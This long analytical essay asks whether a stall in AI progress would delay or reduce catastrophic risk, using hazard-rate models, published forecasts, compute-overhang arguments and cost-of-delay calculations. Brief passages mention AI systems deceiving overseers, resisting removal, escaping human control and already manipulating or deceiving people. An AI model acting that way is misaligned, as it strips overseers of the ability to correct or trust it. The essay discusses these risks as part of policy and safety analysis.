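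Whether the buffer gets longer depends on the kind of stall. Under flat spending, an ability that first required a $1 billion run would take seven to fourteen years to reach the $1 million level, up from about five. But the buffer would end sooner if another developer published a model with the same ability, and open-weight models now trail the frontier by only months. The buffer could be shortest after a plateau, because followers would have caught up with the leaders by the time someone found a way to make progress again.

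Defenders would also lose some of the advantage of having better AI. Pilz and colleagues expect leading developers to use their strongest models to find and fix weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them. Once everyone has models of about the same quality, the leaders can still run more copies. Extra copies may be enough for computer security, where defenders can use them to check a great deal of software. They would help less in biology, where even a much better model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one had helped to design. The best time to start building defenses is therefore early in a stall, while the leaders still have better models, but AI safety could by then have lost its funding and political support in a crash.

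These defences also work mainly against misuse. Toner says her argument does not cover AI that escapes human control, because people have long experience with dangerous tools and none with machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues discuss a gradual loss of control, in which companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI until nobody can oversee them. Their suggested responses include requiring human approval for high-stakes decisions and removing harmful AI systems from positions of power. A long stall would give institutions time to set such rules and find out whether people follow them. The rules would be much less effective against a system that could deceive its overseers or resist removal.

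The spread of AI could also reduce the danger that a single company or state uses a large lead to dominate everyone else. If many developers had similar systems, none could easily impose its will, and an AI that acted against human interests would face others of similar ability. That protection would last only while the systems stayed similar. Pilz and colleagues note that in direct competition, such as trading or law, even a small advantage can bring a disproportionate reward. If Byrnes is right that a new method could go from its first promising results to ASI within two years, whoever found it could get ahead of the rest before they had time to copy it.

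## Does the yearly chance of dangerous AI fall during a stall?

A long stall would put more developers within reach of dangerous AI, but it would also slow each of them down. Some forecasters expect the slowdown to reduce the yearly chance of dangerous AI arriving (the hazard rate) so much that if it doesn't arrive before the inputs stop growing, it may not arrive for decades.

If h₁ is the hazard rate in the first year, h₂ in the second, and so on, the chance that dangerous AI has still not arrived after *t* years is

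S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

If the yearly chance of dangerous AI stays at 10 percent, S, the chance that none has arrived, is 35 percent after ten years. If a stall cut the yearly chance to 2 percent, S would be 82 percent after ten years and 55 percent after thirty.

A constant hazard rate, however low, makes the eventual arrival of dangerous AI certain, but one that keeps falling may not. If the rate starts at 5 percent and loses a tenth of its value each year, the chance that dangerous AI ever arrives is only about 40 percent. Anyone who says that a stall only postpones the danger is assuming that the hazard rate doesn't fall like this.

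### "This decade or bust"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the yearly chance of reaching AGI was unusually high and would drop. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness, he writes that he used to doubt forecasts of AGI this decade because it seemed unreasonable to treat one decade as special. He changed his mind when he decided that the main uncertainty is how much effective compute AGI needs, so the probability should be spread over orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute rather than over calendar years. He expected developers to cross more than ten OOMs this decade, whereas Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, delivered only 1 to 1.5 per decade at its best.

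He thought most of this growth could happen only once. Developers used to spend a million dollars on a model and would be building clusters worth $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2030, which is about as much as the economy can afford. After that, spending could grow only as fast as the economy, about 2 percent a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase would take 116 years. Chip designers can switch from general-purpose chips to specialised AI chips only once, and AI labs can't keep expanding their research staff quickly once they have hired most of the best scientists and engineers. He therefore expected "a slow slog" after the early 2030s.

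Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar view in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He thinks training compute cannot keep growing more than fourfold a year past 2030, because of limits on chips, power and the share of GDP available for training. Progress would then have to come mostly from algorithms, where the easy ideas will also run out, so the yearly probability of AGI "craters". He had some doubts about the phrase "this decade or bust" and said "bust" means a lower chance per year.

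*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026, explains how the slowdown might happen. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, already uses about half of its most advanced production capacity for AI chips. Once they take up nearly all of it, output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only one company, ASML, makes them. 80,000 Hours thinks ASML might be able to support only 20 percent annual growth in world chip production from 2029. If chips also improved 30 percent a year, the compute available for training would grow about 50 percent a year. Progress that used to take two years would then take three to five, or five to seven if the research workforce also grew much more slowly.

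80,000 Hours gives a 40 percent chance of transformative AI in the next few years, a 30 percent chance that it comes later but before 2036, and 30 percent to everything else, including a long wait. If the first period runs to the end of 2029, the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives, if it hasn't already, averages about 15 percent until then and 11 percent from 2030 to 2035. That is a much smaller drop than the word "bust" suggests. But 80,000 Hours says these odds can easily move by 25 points depending on the day. It also expects an AI that is close to transformative in 2029 to get there in the early 2030s despite slower growth.

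A stall would probably leave the limits on electricity and chip production in place, because AI sales would grow more slowly if AI stopped improving. Sales of frontier AI have reached about $100 billion a year and have more than tripled every year since 2022. If they reached trillions, developers could pay two or three times as much for electricity, and TSMC, which has invested only $150 billion over the past five years, could build far more factories.

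### Ten orders of magnitude

An example shows how much a stall could lower the yearly chance of dangerous AI. Suppose dangerous AI needs more effective compute than anyone has today, and the required amount is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next ten orders of magnitude (OOMs). Each OOM that developers cross then has a 10 percent chance of containing the required amount.

With no stall, effective compute grows twelvefold a year at the illustrative rates used earlier. That is 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, so developers cross the whole range in a little over nine years.

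With flat spending and chips that improve 49 percent a year, a dollar buys 54 times as much compute after ten years, a gain of 1.73 OOMs. Compute for experiments also grows 54-fold. In the middle case of the idea-production law, where λ and β are both 1, efficiency then improves by

A(10) = 1 + 1.10 × (54 − 1) / 0.40 ≈ 147

or 2.17 OOMs. Together that makes 3.9 OOMs, which means a 39 percent chance that dangerous AI has arrived.

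With flat compute, only the algorithms improve, by about 12-fold over ten years in the same middle case. That is 1.08 orders of magnitude, as much as developers now cross in one year, and it gives an 11 percent chance of dangerous AI.

| What stops growing | OOMs crossed in ten years | Arrived within 10 years | Arrived within 20 years | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.8 | 100% | 100% | 5 years |
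| Spending, while chips improve 49% a year | 3.9 | 39% | 74% | 13 years |
| Spending, while chips improve 20% a year | 2.3 | 23% | 39% | 27 years |
| Compute | 1.1 | 11% | 14% | 91,000 years |

Although the last figure is not a forecast, it implies that in this model, better algorithms alone would not cross half the range in any period worth planning for.

The hazard rate is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) crossed in a year divided by the number still left. Without a stall, it rises from 11 percent in the first year to 19 percent in the fifth, because each year without dangerous AI leaves fewer OOMs to cross. With flat spending and fast-improving chips, it drops to about 5 percent and stays close to that for all ten years. With flat compute, it starts at 3 percent and falls to about 0.5 percent by the tenth year.

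If chips improved 20 percent a year, the rate that seemed more reasonable for a long stall, there would be a 61 percent chance that dangerous AI still had not arrived after twenty years of flat spending. A stall could therefore postpone the risk by decades, which is further ahead than most companies or governments plan.

The stall might also end. If compute and algorithms returned to their old growth rates after ten years of flat compute, developers would cross the remaining 8.9 OOMs in a little over eight years. The stall would then only have postponed the danger, by nine years. Aschenbrenner's slow slog is different because he expects spending to reach a ceiling that rises only with the economy. Such a ceiling would keep the hazard rate low for as long as it lasted.

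### Why ten, and why equally likely?

Ten OOMs is a round number, close to what Aschenbrenner expected developers to cross this decade. Each OOM gets the same probability because we don't know where the requirement lies. The answer depends heavily on this width. If the range were only five OOMs wide, ten years of flat spending with chips improving 49 percent a year would cover 78 percent of it, and ten years of flat compute would cover 22 percent. If it were twenty OOMs wide, flat spending would cover about 19 percent and flat compute about 5 percent.

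The yearly chance depends just as much on how the probability is spread across levels of effective compute. Under flat compute, early gains come much faster than later ones. Developers reach three times today's effective compute in about two years, ten times in about eight years, and a hundred times in ninety. If dangerous AI needs only a small increase in effective compute, even a severe stall delays it only briefly.

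Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace human AI researchers in 2027, which is some reason to put extra weight on the near end of the range. If half the probability lies in the next two OOMs and the other half is spread over the following eight, the chance of arrival within ten years is 27 percent instead of 11 with flat compute, and 62 percent instead of 39 with flat spending and chips improving 49 percent a year.

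AI that helps with research would raise these figures too. If it helps as much as Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate, algorithms would improve about 55-fold, or 1.7 OOMs, over ten years of flat compute, giving a 17 percent chance. If the help became strong enough for progress to sustain itself, the yearly chance of dangerous AI would rise during the stall. 80,000 Hours treats whether this will happen as the deciding question, and expects the answer between 2028 and 2032.

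Developers can also make up for limited training compute by letting a model think for longer. 80,000 Hours cites a 2023 estimate from Epoch AI that a model which thinks 100,000 times longer can match one trained with 1,000 times more compute. That is three OOMs, almost a third of the range in the example. No company could afford this for all its customers, but a government or a large lab could do it for a few problems, including some in AI research. If longer thinking counted fully towards the requirement, some of the probability assigned to later years would move to the start of the stall. It probably counts only in part, because developers couldn't run many copies of an AI that needs so much compute for each answer.

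### What if the missing input is an idea?

Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, argues much as Aschenbrenner does that the yearly chance of AI is high now because developers are increasing compute much faster than they used to. *Views on when AGI comes*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, replies that this argument works only if developers are scaling up every input that AGI needs. It argues that AGI needs several significant new ideas about intelligence, which few people can produce. It adds that many new researchers work on variations of existing methods, and that adding people does little to speed up discoveries that depend on one another.

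Under this view, the hazard rate instead rises with time, even if compute stays flat. The essay suggests modelling the wait with Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for several events to happen one after another when each has a constant chance. Suppose AGI needs two ideas in sequence, and each has an 8 percent chance per year once researchers are ready for it. The chance that both arrive within ten years is then 19 percent. The hazard rate is zero in the first year, because the second idea has to wait for the first, and reaches about 3.5 percent by the tenth.

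The 8 percent comes from Daniel Kokotajlo. A comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* quotes him as guessing "maybe like 8%/yr" for a breakthrough that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two. If one such breakthrough is enough, that rate gives a 57 percent chance of it arriving within ten years, close to the 53 percent that Lindy's rule gave for an advance as large as the transformer. But Kokotajlo's guess assumes that developers then scale up the new method. A stall in compute would make scaling take longer, and a stall in funding could also reduce the number of people looking for a breakthrough. If the yearly chance fell to 4 percent, the ten-year chance would drop to 34 percent.

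The essay gives AGI a 3 to 10 percent chance in the next 10 to 15 years and a 40 to 45 percent chance in the 45 years after that, with a median around 2075. Taking the middle of each range, the yearly chance of AGI, if it hasn't arrived yet, averages about 0.5 percent in the first period and 1.3 percent in the second. The essay calls its estimates rough guesses and says it isn't clear how many ideas are missing.

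### What do published forecasts imply?

Forecasters usually publish dates and not hazard rates, but one can be worked out from the other. If the chance of no arrival is S₀ at the start of a period and S₁ after *n* years, the average hazard rate is

1 − (S₁ / S₀)^(1/n)

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and people with a strong record of predicting events ("superforecasters"). The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert gives it a 25 percent chance of happening by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20, 40 and 60 percent, which are approximate because the medians come from separate questions.

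The philosopher Toby Ord collected other forecasts in *Broad timelines* (2026) and added his own. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 percent range from 3 to 100 years. He also converted one of Kokotajlo's forecasts, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, into US presidential terms. The result was 28 percent for the current term, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after that and 24 percent for everything later.

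| Forecast | Average yearly chance at first | Next | Then | Furthest out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 15% (to 2029) | 11% (2030–35) | – | – |
| Kokotajlo | 10% (to 2028) | 15% (2029–32) | 10% (2033–36) | 6% (2037–50) |
| Ord | 4% (to 2030) | 6% (2031–37) | 2% (2038 on) | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 2% (to 2038) | 3% (2039–49) | 3% (2050–64) | 2% (2065–99) |

The rows refer to different milestones, so we can compare how the rates change over time but not their levels. Kokotajlo's hazard rate peaks in the next presidential term and then falls by more than half, and Ord's falls to about a third of its peak. The median expert's rate barely changes all century, which is hard to reconcile with rapid progress this decade followed by slow progress.

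A forecaster's rate can also fall without any expected slowdown in progress. Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to be easy, with a hazard rate of 20 percent, or hard, with a rate of 1 percent. Their overall rate is 10.5 percent in the first year. After ten years without AGI, they would be fairly sure it was hard, and their rate would be 3 percent, even though the inputs had not changed. This could partly explain the fall in Kokotajlo's and Ord's figures.

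The expert panel's forecasts may also be too slow. The panel defined AGI strictly, as a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs at most five times as much as human labour, and dangerous AI could arrive well before that. The median expert expected the 80 percent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but Anthropic's Mythos model was already at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

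These forecasts change quickly. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 33 superforecasters surveyed in 2022 gave a median 25 percent chance of AGI by 2048. The superforecasters in the 2026 panel gave about 40 percent by 2047, although the two surveys defined AGI differently. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026.

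Forecasters can also predict a very long wait for dangerous AI by multiplying the chances of each condition it requires. If there are ten conditions, each with a 60 percent chance, the chance that all ten hold is 0.6 percent. That figure is too low if strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, as better algorithms can for scarce chips, or if meeting one condition makes the others more likely. The method still helps describe a stall, because a crash could simultaneously lower the chances of getting enough chips, money and researchers.

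Few of these forecasts state their assumptions about inputs. Sentinel, a group that forecasts global catastrophes, does, but it assumes that no government or company deliberately slows AI down and that no catastrophe intervenes. On those assumptions, its median for ASI is 2039, with a range from 2028 to 2050. The closest thing to a forecast for slower inputs is the AI Futures Model's run with compute frozen in 2027, in which progress fell to about a quarter of its former rate. In the ten-OOM example, a quarter of the usual rate would cross 2.7 OOMs in ten years and give a 27 percent chance of arrival. That is more than double the 11 percent for flat compute, because in the AI Futures Model the research staff keeps growing and AI does some of the work.

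## Does a delay lower the total risk?

A stall that lowers the hazard rate makes dangerous AI less likely to arrive in any given year. The total risk also depends on how dangerous an arrival would be. It is the sum over all years of *p(t)* × *r(t)*, where *p(t)* is the chance that dangerous AI first arrives in year *t* and *r(t)* is the chance that a catastrophe follows if it does.

The hazard rates supply the first factor. The chance of arrival in year *t* is the chance that dangerous AI had not arrived by the end of the year before, multiplied by that year's hazard rate:

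p(t) = S(t − 1) × hₜ

If a stall delays every possible arrival date by ten years, the values of *p* stay the same, but each one now multiplies the *r* of a year ten years later. The total risk then stays the same, as the bold reading of the argument claims, only if *r* doesn't change over time. If the stall also makes dangerous AI less likely ever to arrive, the total risk falls even if *r* is constant.

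Suppose *r* is 20 percent today and halves every fifteen years. After a ten-year delay it is 20% × 2^(−10/15), or 12.6 percent, so the delay removes 37 percent of the risk. If *r* never changes, the delay doesn't reduce the risk. If *r* doubles every fifteen years, the delay raises the risk to 32 percent.

In the ten-OOM example from the last section, the arrival could come at any time in the next nine years or so without a stall. With flat spending and chips that improve 49 percent a year, it could come at any time in the next 28 years. The table gives the total risk if *r* starts at 20 percent.

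| How *r* changes | No stall | Every date ten years later | Flat spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 15 years | 16% | 10% | 12% |
| Stays constant | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Doubles every 15 years | 25% | 40% | 40% |

With flat compute, however, dangerous AI had only a 14 percent chance of arriving within twenty years. If *r* stays at 20 percent, the risk over those two decades is under 3 percent.

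### How fast could the danger fall?

The fifteen years in the example are an assumption, and nobody has a measured figure to replace them. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) says nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. He bases the numbers in his model on the AI Futures Project's judgments. The model describes a lab that already has an automated coder and is 18 months from AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything. In the model, if the lab put all its compute into safety research, the danger from any given AI model would halve every 2.9 months.

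That is about sixty times faster than in the example, and it would make even a short delay very valuable. At full speed, Gan's lab has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If it delays by up to a year to work on safety first, then develops at the old pace, the chance falls to 8 percent, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet its limit on monthly risk. But a stall doesn't by itself move any chips to safety research. In Gan's baseline, the lab uses 5 percent of its compute for safety and 50 percent for capabilities research.

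Gan also separates two dangers that the formula for total risk combines. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties, and state hazard comes from keeping a model of a given strength in use over time. A stall stops step hazard but not state hazard. If today's best models carried a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each month, the chance over ten years would be about 70 percent. A stall that starts when models are already dangerous therefore makes things worse, unless people use the time to make those models safer.

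More time could also relieve the pressure to race. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, imagines two countries that each expect a 50 percent chance of extinction if they build ASI first and a 60 percent chance if their rival does. If neither rushes, the chance is 10 percent. A country that expects its rival to rush has reason to rush too, but one that expects its rival to wait may well prefer to wait. A stall that held both countries back equally would let them avoid the race without a treaty. An embargo that held back only one country, or a stall that one of them expected to end soon, would not.

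Laws and inspections also need time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI moves much faster than political institutions. Carlsmith thinks the law should require developers to make a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe, and to have a neutral third party certify it. He thinks the safety case should be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. Regulators learn which rules work by enforcing them, which is easier if the system they inspected last year is still the newest one.

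Better defences against misuse would help, for the reasons given in the discussion of adaptation buffers, but more against some threats than others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (MIRI, 2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against.

### Can safety research advance without stronger models?

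If frontier models stopped improving, safety researchers would have to work with the models they already had. Whether that would hold them back depends on how much of what they learn from weaker systems applies to stronger ones.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI is built. Before then, researchers can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they don't know the design that will matter, so progress is moderate. Once AGI exists, they get a "safety windfall" because they can probe the actual system and use its abilities to help them. He guesses that progress would be very fast for weeks or months, fast for about another year, moderate for several more years, and very slow after that. If he is right, a delay just after AGI would allow much more safety progress than a stall of the same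 length before it. *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), by Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, agrees that time is more valuable near the end, when models are stronger and people have a clearer idea of what they are dealing with.

The recent evidence is mixed. Gan reports that Amodei, writing in 2026, thinks today's models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, and that slowing down could give researchers another year or two for alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). If he is right, researchers have gained a lot from stronger models, but they could also make good use of a stall that began now. However, METR's staff, as noted earlier, saw no use in the evaluations that AI models designed for them. Current models seem to speed up the coding in safety research but help much less with deciding what to test.

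Researchers already have many failures to study. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* argues that current AI systems manipulate and deceive people because they pursue simple goals in ways nobody intended, which is the alignment problem on a small scale. Researchers don't need a stronger model to find out why this happens. Recently, developers have often replaced a model before outsiders understood it. A stall that kept a model in use for years would give researchers time to finish studying it.

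The value of safety research done during a stall also depends on the kind of stall. Under flat spending or flat compute, the systems that eventually become dangerous would probably descend from today's, and much of what researchers learn would carry over. If progress resumes only after a new idea, that knowledge might not carry over. If Byrnes is right about brain-like AI, researchers would learn little about the system that mattered from ten years of work on LLMs, and they would have at most two years between the first promising results from brain-like AI and ASI. Gan also finds that the lab needs much more productive research to keep its promises if safety knowledge loses value as models change.

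So *r* probably falls during a stall, but mostly at the start. If it halved in the first five years and then stayed constant, a twenty-year stall would lower the risk no more than a five-year one.

### What if progress restarts all at once?

A compute overhang could undo some of this. If developers could suddenly use all the computing power that had piled up during the stall, they might make several years' worth of progress in one. Safety researchers and governments would then have less time with each new generation of models than if the stall had never happened.

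Stein-Perlman describes two extreme outcomes that could follow a temporary limit on training compute. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a five-year pause delays capabilities by five years. In the other, capabilities jump to where they would have been without the limit. He expects something in between, partly because developers learn from each training run. A run of 10^28 FLOP goes better if the same lab did one of 10^27 the year before. Capabilities can jump only if the limit ends suddenly or developers find a way around it.

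Gan's model assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. Suppose a law stopped AI developers from using new chips for research, but they kept buying them on a flat budget. If chips improved 49 percent a year, developers would have 54 times as much compute after ten years, and research would restart at more than seven times its old speed. If chips improved only 20 percent a year, it would restart at about 2.5 times its old speed. Labs don't have to use the extra chips to go faster. In Gan's scenario, where compute quadruples every year, a lab that starts a year late can repeat the original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half and spend the rest on safety, though competitors would make that hard.

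The same growth makes an agreement harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which a follower needs 12 months to catch up with the frontier at the start, but under six months after both sides have honoured the pause for two years. Inspectors would then have about half as long to notice cheating.

The size of an overhang depends on what caused the stall. Flat spending creates almost none, because developers use the chips they buy. A war or embargo that destroys or blocks chips creates none. A legal cap on training runs creates a larger overhang the longer it lasts, as does a plateau in which companies keep building data centres but methods don't improve. A plateau could easily be the worst case, since nobody decides when it ends.

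There is little historical evidence that technologies leap forward after a pause. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023), AI Impacts looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good examples. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war, while engineers kept improving aircraft engines. Jet-powered cars broke the record repeatedly from 1963, but didn't quite return to the old trend. Advocates of nuclear power expect far less than such a leap. They think lighter regulation could make reactors ten times cheaper, as they were in the 1960s, whereas a return to the industry's early trend would cut the cost about a millionfold.

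The same study offers reasons for this. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. When biologists ended their moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments in 1975, they replaced it with strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors, who can return quickly, and talented people, who take longer. Since AI is one of the biggest markets for GPUs, chip makers would improve them more slowly if AI developers stopped buying. A 2024 essay, *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, adds that a pause would shrink research and the supporting infrastructure, so developers would face other shortages when they restarted, even with plenty of chips.

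These are good reasons to expect no large leap after a long ban or a crash, but they are weaker for a plateau, because investors and researchers could stay in the field throughout. The historical cases are also a poor comparison for a technology that might speed up its own development. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post suggests that developers who can't get more compute would look for much more efficient methods, some of which would also work better at large scale. AI could then be more advanced after the cap than it would have been without one.

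### Failed predictions

A stall would probably damage the credibility of the people who are supposed to use the extra time. Forecasters have published specific dates, and some now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027. If nothing of the kind had happened by 2032, many people would conclude that the danger had been imaginary. That wouldn't follow, because a stall in funding or chips isn't evidence about whether a more capable AI would be safe.

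The essay on an LLM bubble predicts that talk of AGI risk would look like sales talk after a crash, because OpenAI and others have used the danger to make their products sound powerful. It also predicts that the young, technically skilled people who now join the field would be put off. Todd has pointed out that many AI safety donors' wealth rises and falls with AI shares, so they would have less money just as arguments about AGI risk lost their appeal.

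The effect of a crash on safety research could matter as much as the length of the stall. Suppose *r* halves every fifteen years entirely because of safety research, and a crash cuts that research in half. If half the research means half the progress, *r* then takes thirty years to halve, and a ten-year delay removes 21 percent of the risk instead of 37. If only a quarter of the research survived, the delay would remove 11 percent.

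A stall could leave people complacent after it ends. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do some good. He also expects that people who give unheeded warnings will be discredited if no catastrophe follows. Governments would then be slower to act on the next warning.

The damage need not be permanent. The bubble essay advises safety researchers to plan for smaller budgets, work more closely with people who study AI's present harms, and work out why LLMs fell short, so that next time they can tell a real approach to AGI from a false one. This preparation would also make them more credible when progress resumed. But they would need funding in the meantime, possibly for a decade.

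### What waiting costs

So far the calculation has counted only the risk from AI. Bostrom's main objection to calls for a halt is that going without superintelligence is also dangerous. About 62 million people die every year, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure most of the diseases that kill them, including ageing, and help prevent wars and pandemics. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

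He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. With *x* as the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching gives a longer life on average if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below 97 percent.

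Waiting for safety research changes the answer. Bostrom assumes that the risk at launch falls at a steady rate *d*, as in the example of halving every fifteen years, for which *d* is about 0.046 a year. With *m₀* as the yearly death rate before launch, *m₁* as the rate after it, and *r₀* as the risk today, the best time to wait is

(1/*d*) × ln[ *r₀* × (*m₀* + *d*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*) ]

He sets *m₀* at 2.5 percent, which gives an average of 40 remaining years. With *d* at 0.046, waiting is better under the formula only if today's risk is above 34 percent, so at 20 percent it is better to launch at once.

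The result depends heavily on Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5 percent. The actual rate is only about 0.75 percent of the world's population, or 62 million people a year. Bostrom's figure is higher because it spreads the deaths of today's young people evenly over the coming decades, although most of them will die much later. The current rate is more realistic for a delay of a few years. At that rate, the formula gives an optimal delay of almost ten years for a starting risk of 20 percent, or somewhat less after accounting for the aging of people alive today.

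His paper also counts only people who are already alive. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) instead looks at how to maximize humanity's chance of survival, weighing the risk of launching AGI against the risk that something else destroys humanity first. Waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of safety work raises the chance of survival by more than the other dangers lower it. The table applies both approaches to a launch risk that halves every fifteen years. For Binder's, it assumes that other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year.

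| Risk if launched today | Best wait for people alive today (Bostrom's formula) | Best wait for humanity's survival (Binder's approach) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 49 years |
| 50% | 8 years | 68 years |
| 90% | 21 years | 81 years |

The risk falls to about 2 percent by the end of each wait in the right-hand column. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent came out as rational for humanity to take, and worried that selfish actors would accept higher ones.

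In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom rejects Bostrom's conclusion as accelerationism, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's analysis implies that older people should want superintelligence sooner than younger people, since they have less time to wait. Haggstrom is 58, but he worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

Bostrom prefers to move quickly until AGI exists and then pause for months or a few years, when safety research would be most productive. By that standard, a stall that began this year would come too early. He also warns that a long pause could last until dangerous AI runs on consumer hardware, where nobody could control it.

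The MIRI team's position is closer to the bottom row of the table. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that learning to build advanced AI safely could take decades of research. The team wants governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development anywhere, and to use it until researchers can justify confidence that resuming development is safe. It admits that this is hard, would slow the benefits of AI, and is not a complete strategy. A stall, however, would end when the money, chips or ideas came back, whether or not the safety research was finished.

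## Which stalls would end the danger for decades?

The claim that a stall only postpones dangerous AI is a special case of an older claim about technology, which Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, called the technological completion conjecture. He proposed that unless scientific and technological work "effectively" ceases, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. On this view, funding decisions can change the order and the dates, but people eventually develop even a neglected technology, because someone reaches it by an indirect route or because general progress makes it so easy that a tiny effort is enough. In AI, the general progress is cheaper chips and better algorithms, and the tiny effort is a small company spending a million dollars to train a model that once cost a billion.

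Bostrom's technological completion conjecture applies only if research does not "effectively cease", so its condition fails once research becomes negligible. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* omits "effectively", and on that wording a few hobbyists would be enough to meet the condition. A crash that halved AI research would still leave far too much research for Bostrom's condition to fail.

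The conjecture also gives no date. Bostrom was writing about the coming centuries and millennia, so a fifty-year interruption wouldn't contradict it. The conjecture therefore doesn't show that a stall hardly matters, though some people cite it for that purpose. If dangerous AI arrived in 2080 instead of 2030, the conjecture would still be true, but most adults alive today would never have faced the danger.

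Bostrom names two ways he could be wrong. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continues.

Critics mostly argue for the second possibility. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds *technological determinism*, the view that technology follows its own logic and dictates how society changes, in most scenarios of AI catastrophe. It argues that forecasters underestimate how much institutions and interests shape what people build. A writer for the Cosmos Institute criticizes Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, for treating full automation as inevitable, a belief the writer calls "more akin to faith than law". Some societies have left useful inventions undeveloped. Potters in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures, but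 nobody there built carts.

These objections weaken a forecast with dates much more than they weaken Bostrom's argument. He rejects strong determinism and accepts that if history were rerun, the industrial revolution might happen elsewhere or not at all. Ancient Mexico had no large animals to pull a cart, and wheeled transport arrived with the Spanish, whose ancestors had used it for thousands of years. One society's choice didn't keep the technology away, because others had continued to use it.

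*Are Technologies Inevitable?* gives reasons why inventors who start from different places may end up with similar technologies. They can survey the possibilities far better than biological evolution, and only a few may be useful. *Technology Forecasting* adds that pessimists tend to focus on one route and show that it is blocked, although a technology needs only one route that works. Suppose there are five routes to dangerous AI, each with a 20 percent chance of success within thirty years. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 percent.

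A stall that lasted for decades would have to disable most of the five supports examined so far: the knowledge researchers already have, better algorithms, cheaper chips, the motives to build, and the spread of frontier-level AI to more developers. Most routes to further progress need the same money and chips, so a single shock could close several of them.

### Technologies that people gave up

People have abandoned valuable technologies for decades, and the reasons show what it might take to stop AI. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, and no airline has flown faster than sound since. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise, closing many of the best routes. Concorde also burned so much fuel per passenger that only British Airways and Air France bought it. The engineering knowledge survived, but there were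 too few customers to pay for a successor. AI would stall for the same reason if customers decided that better models weren't worth the extra cost. That hasn't happened yet, and sales of frontier AI have more than tripled every year since 2022. Even supersonic flight may return, since President Trump ordered an end to the American ban in 2025 and a start-up is developing a new airliner.

Crewed Moon landings stopped for longer. Astronauts landed six times between 1969 and 1972, and nobody has walked on the Moon since. The US government was the programme's only customer, and its main aim was to beat the Soviet Union. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at over 4 percent in 1966, was already falling before the first landing, and was below 1 percent by 1975. The factories that made the rockets closed and the teams dispersed, so much of the practical knowledge was lost. AI has many paying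 customers and several competing developers, so no single funder can end it by losing interest. A government project to build superintelligence would be easier to end this way, though winning that race would bring continuing power and profit as well as prestige.

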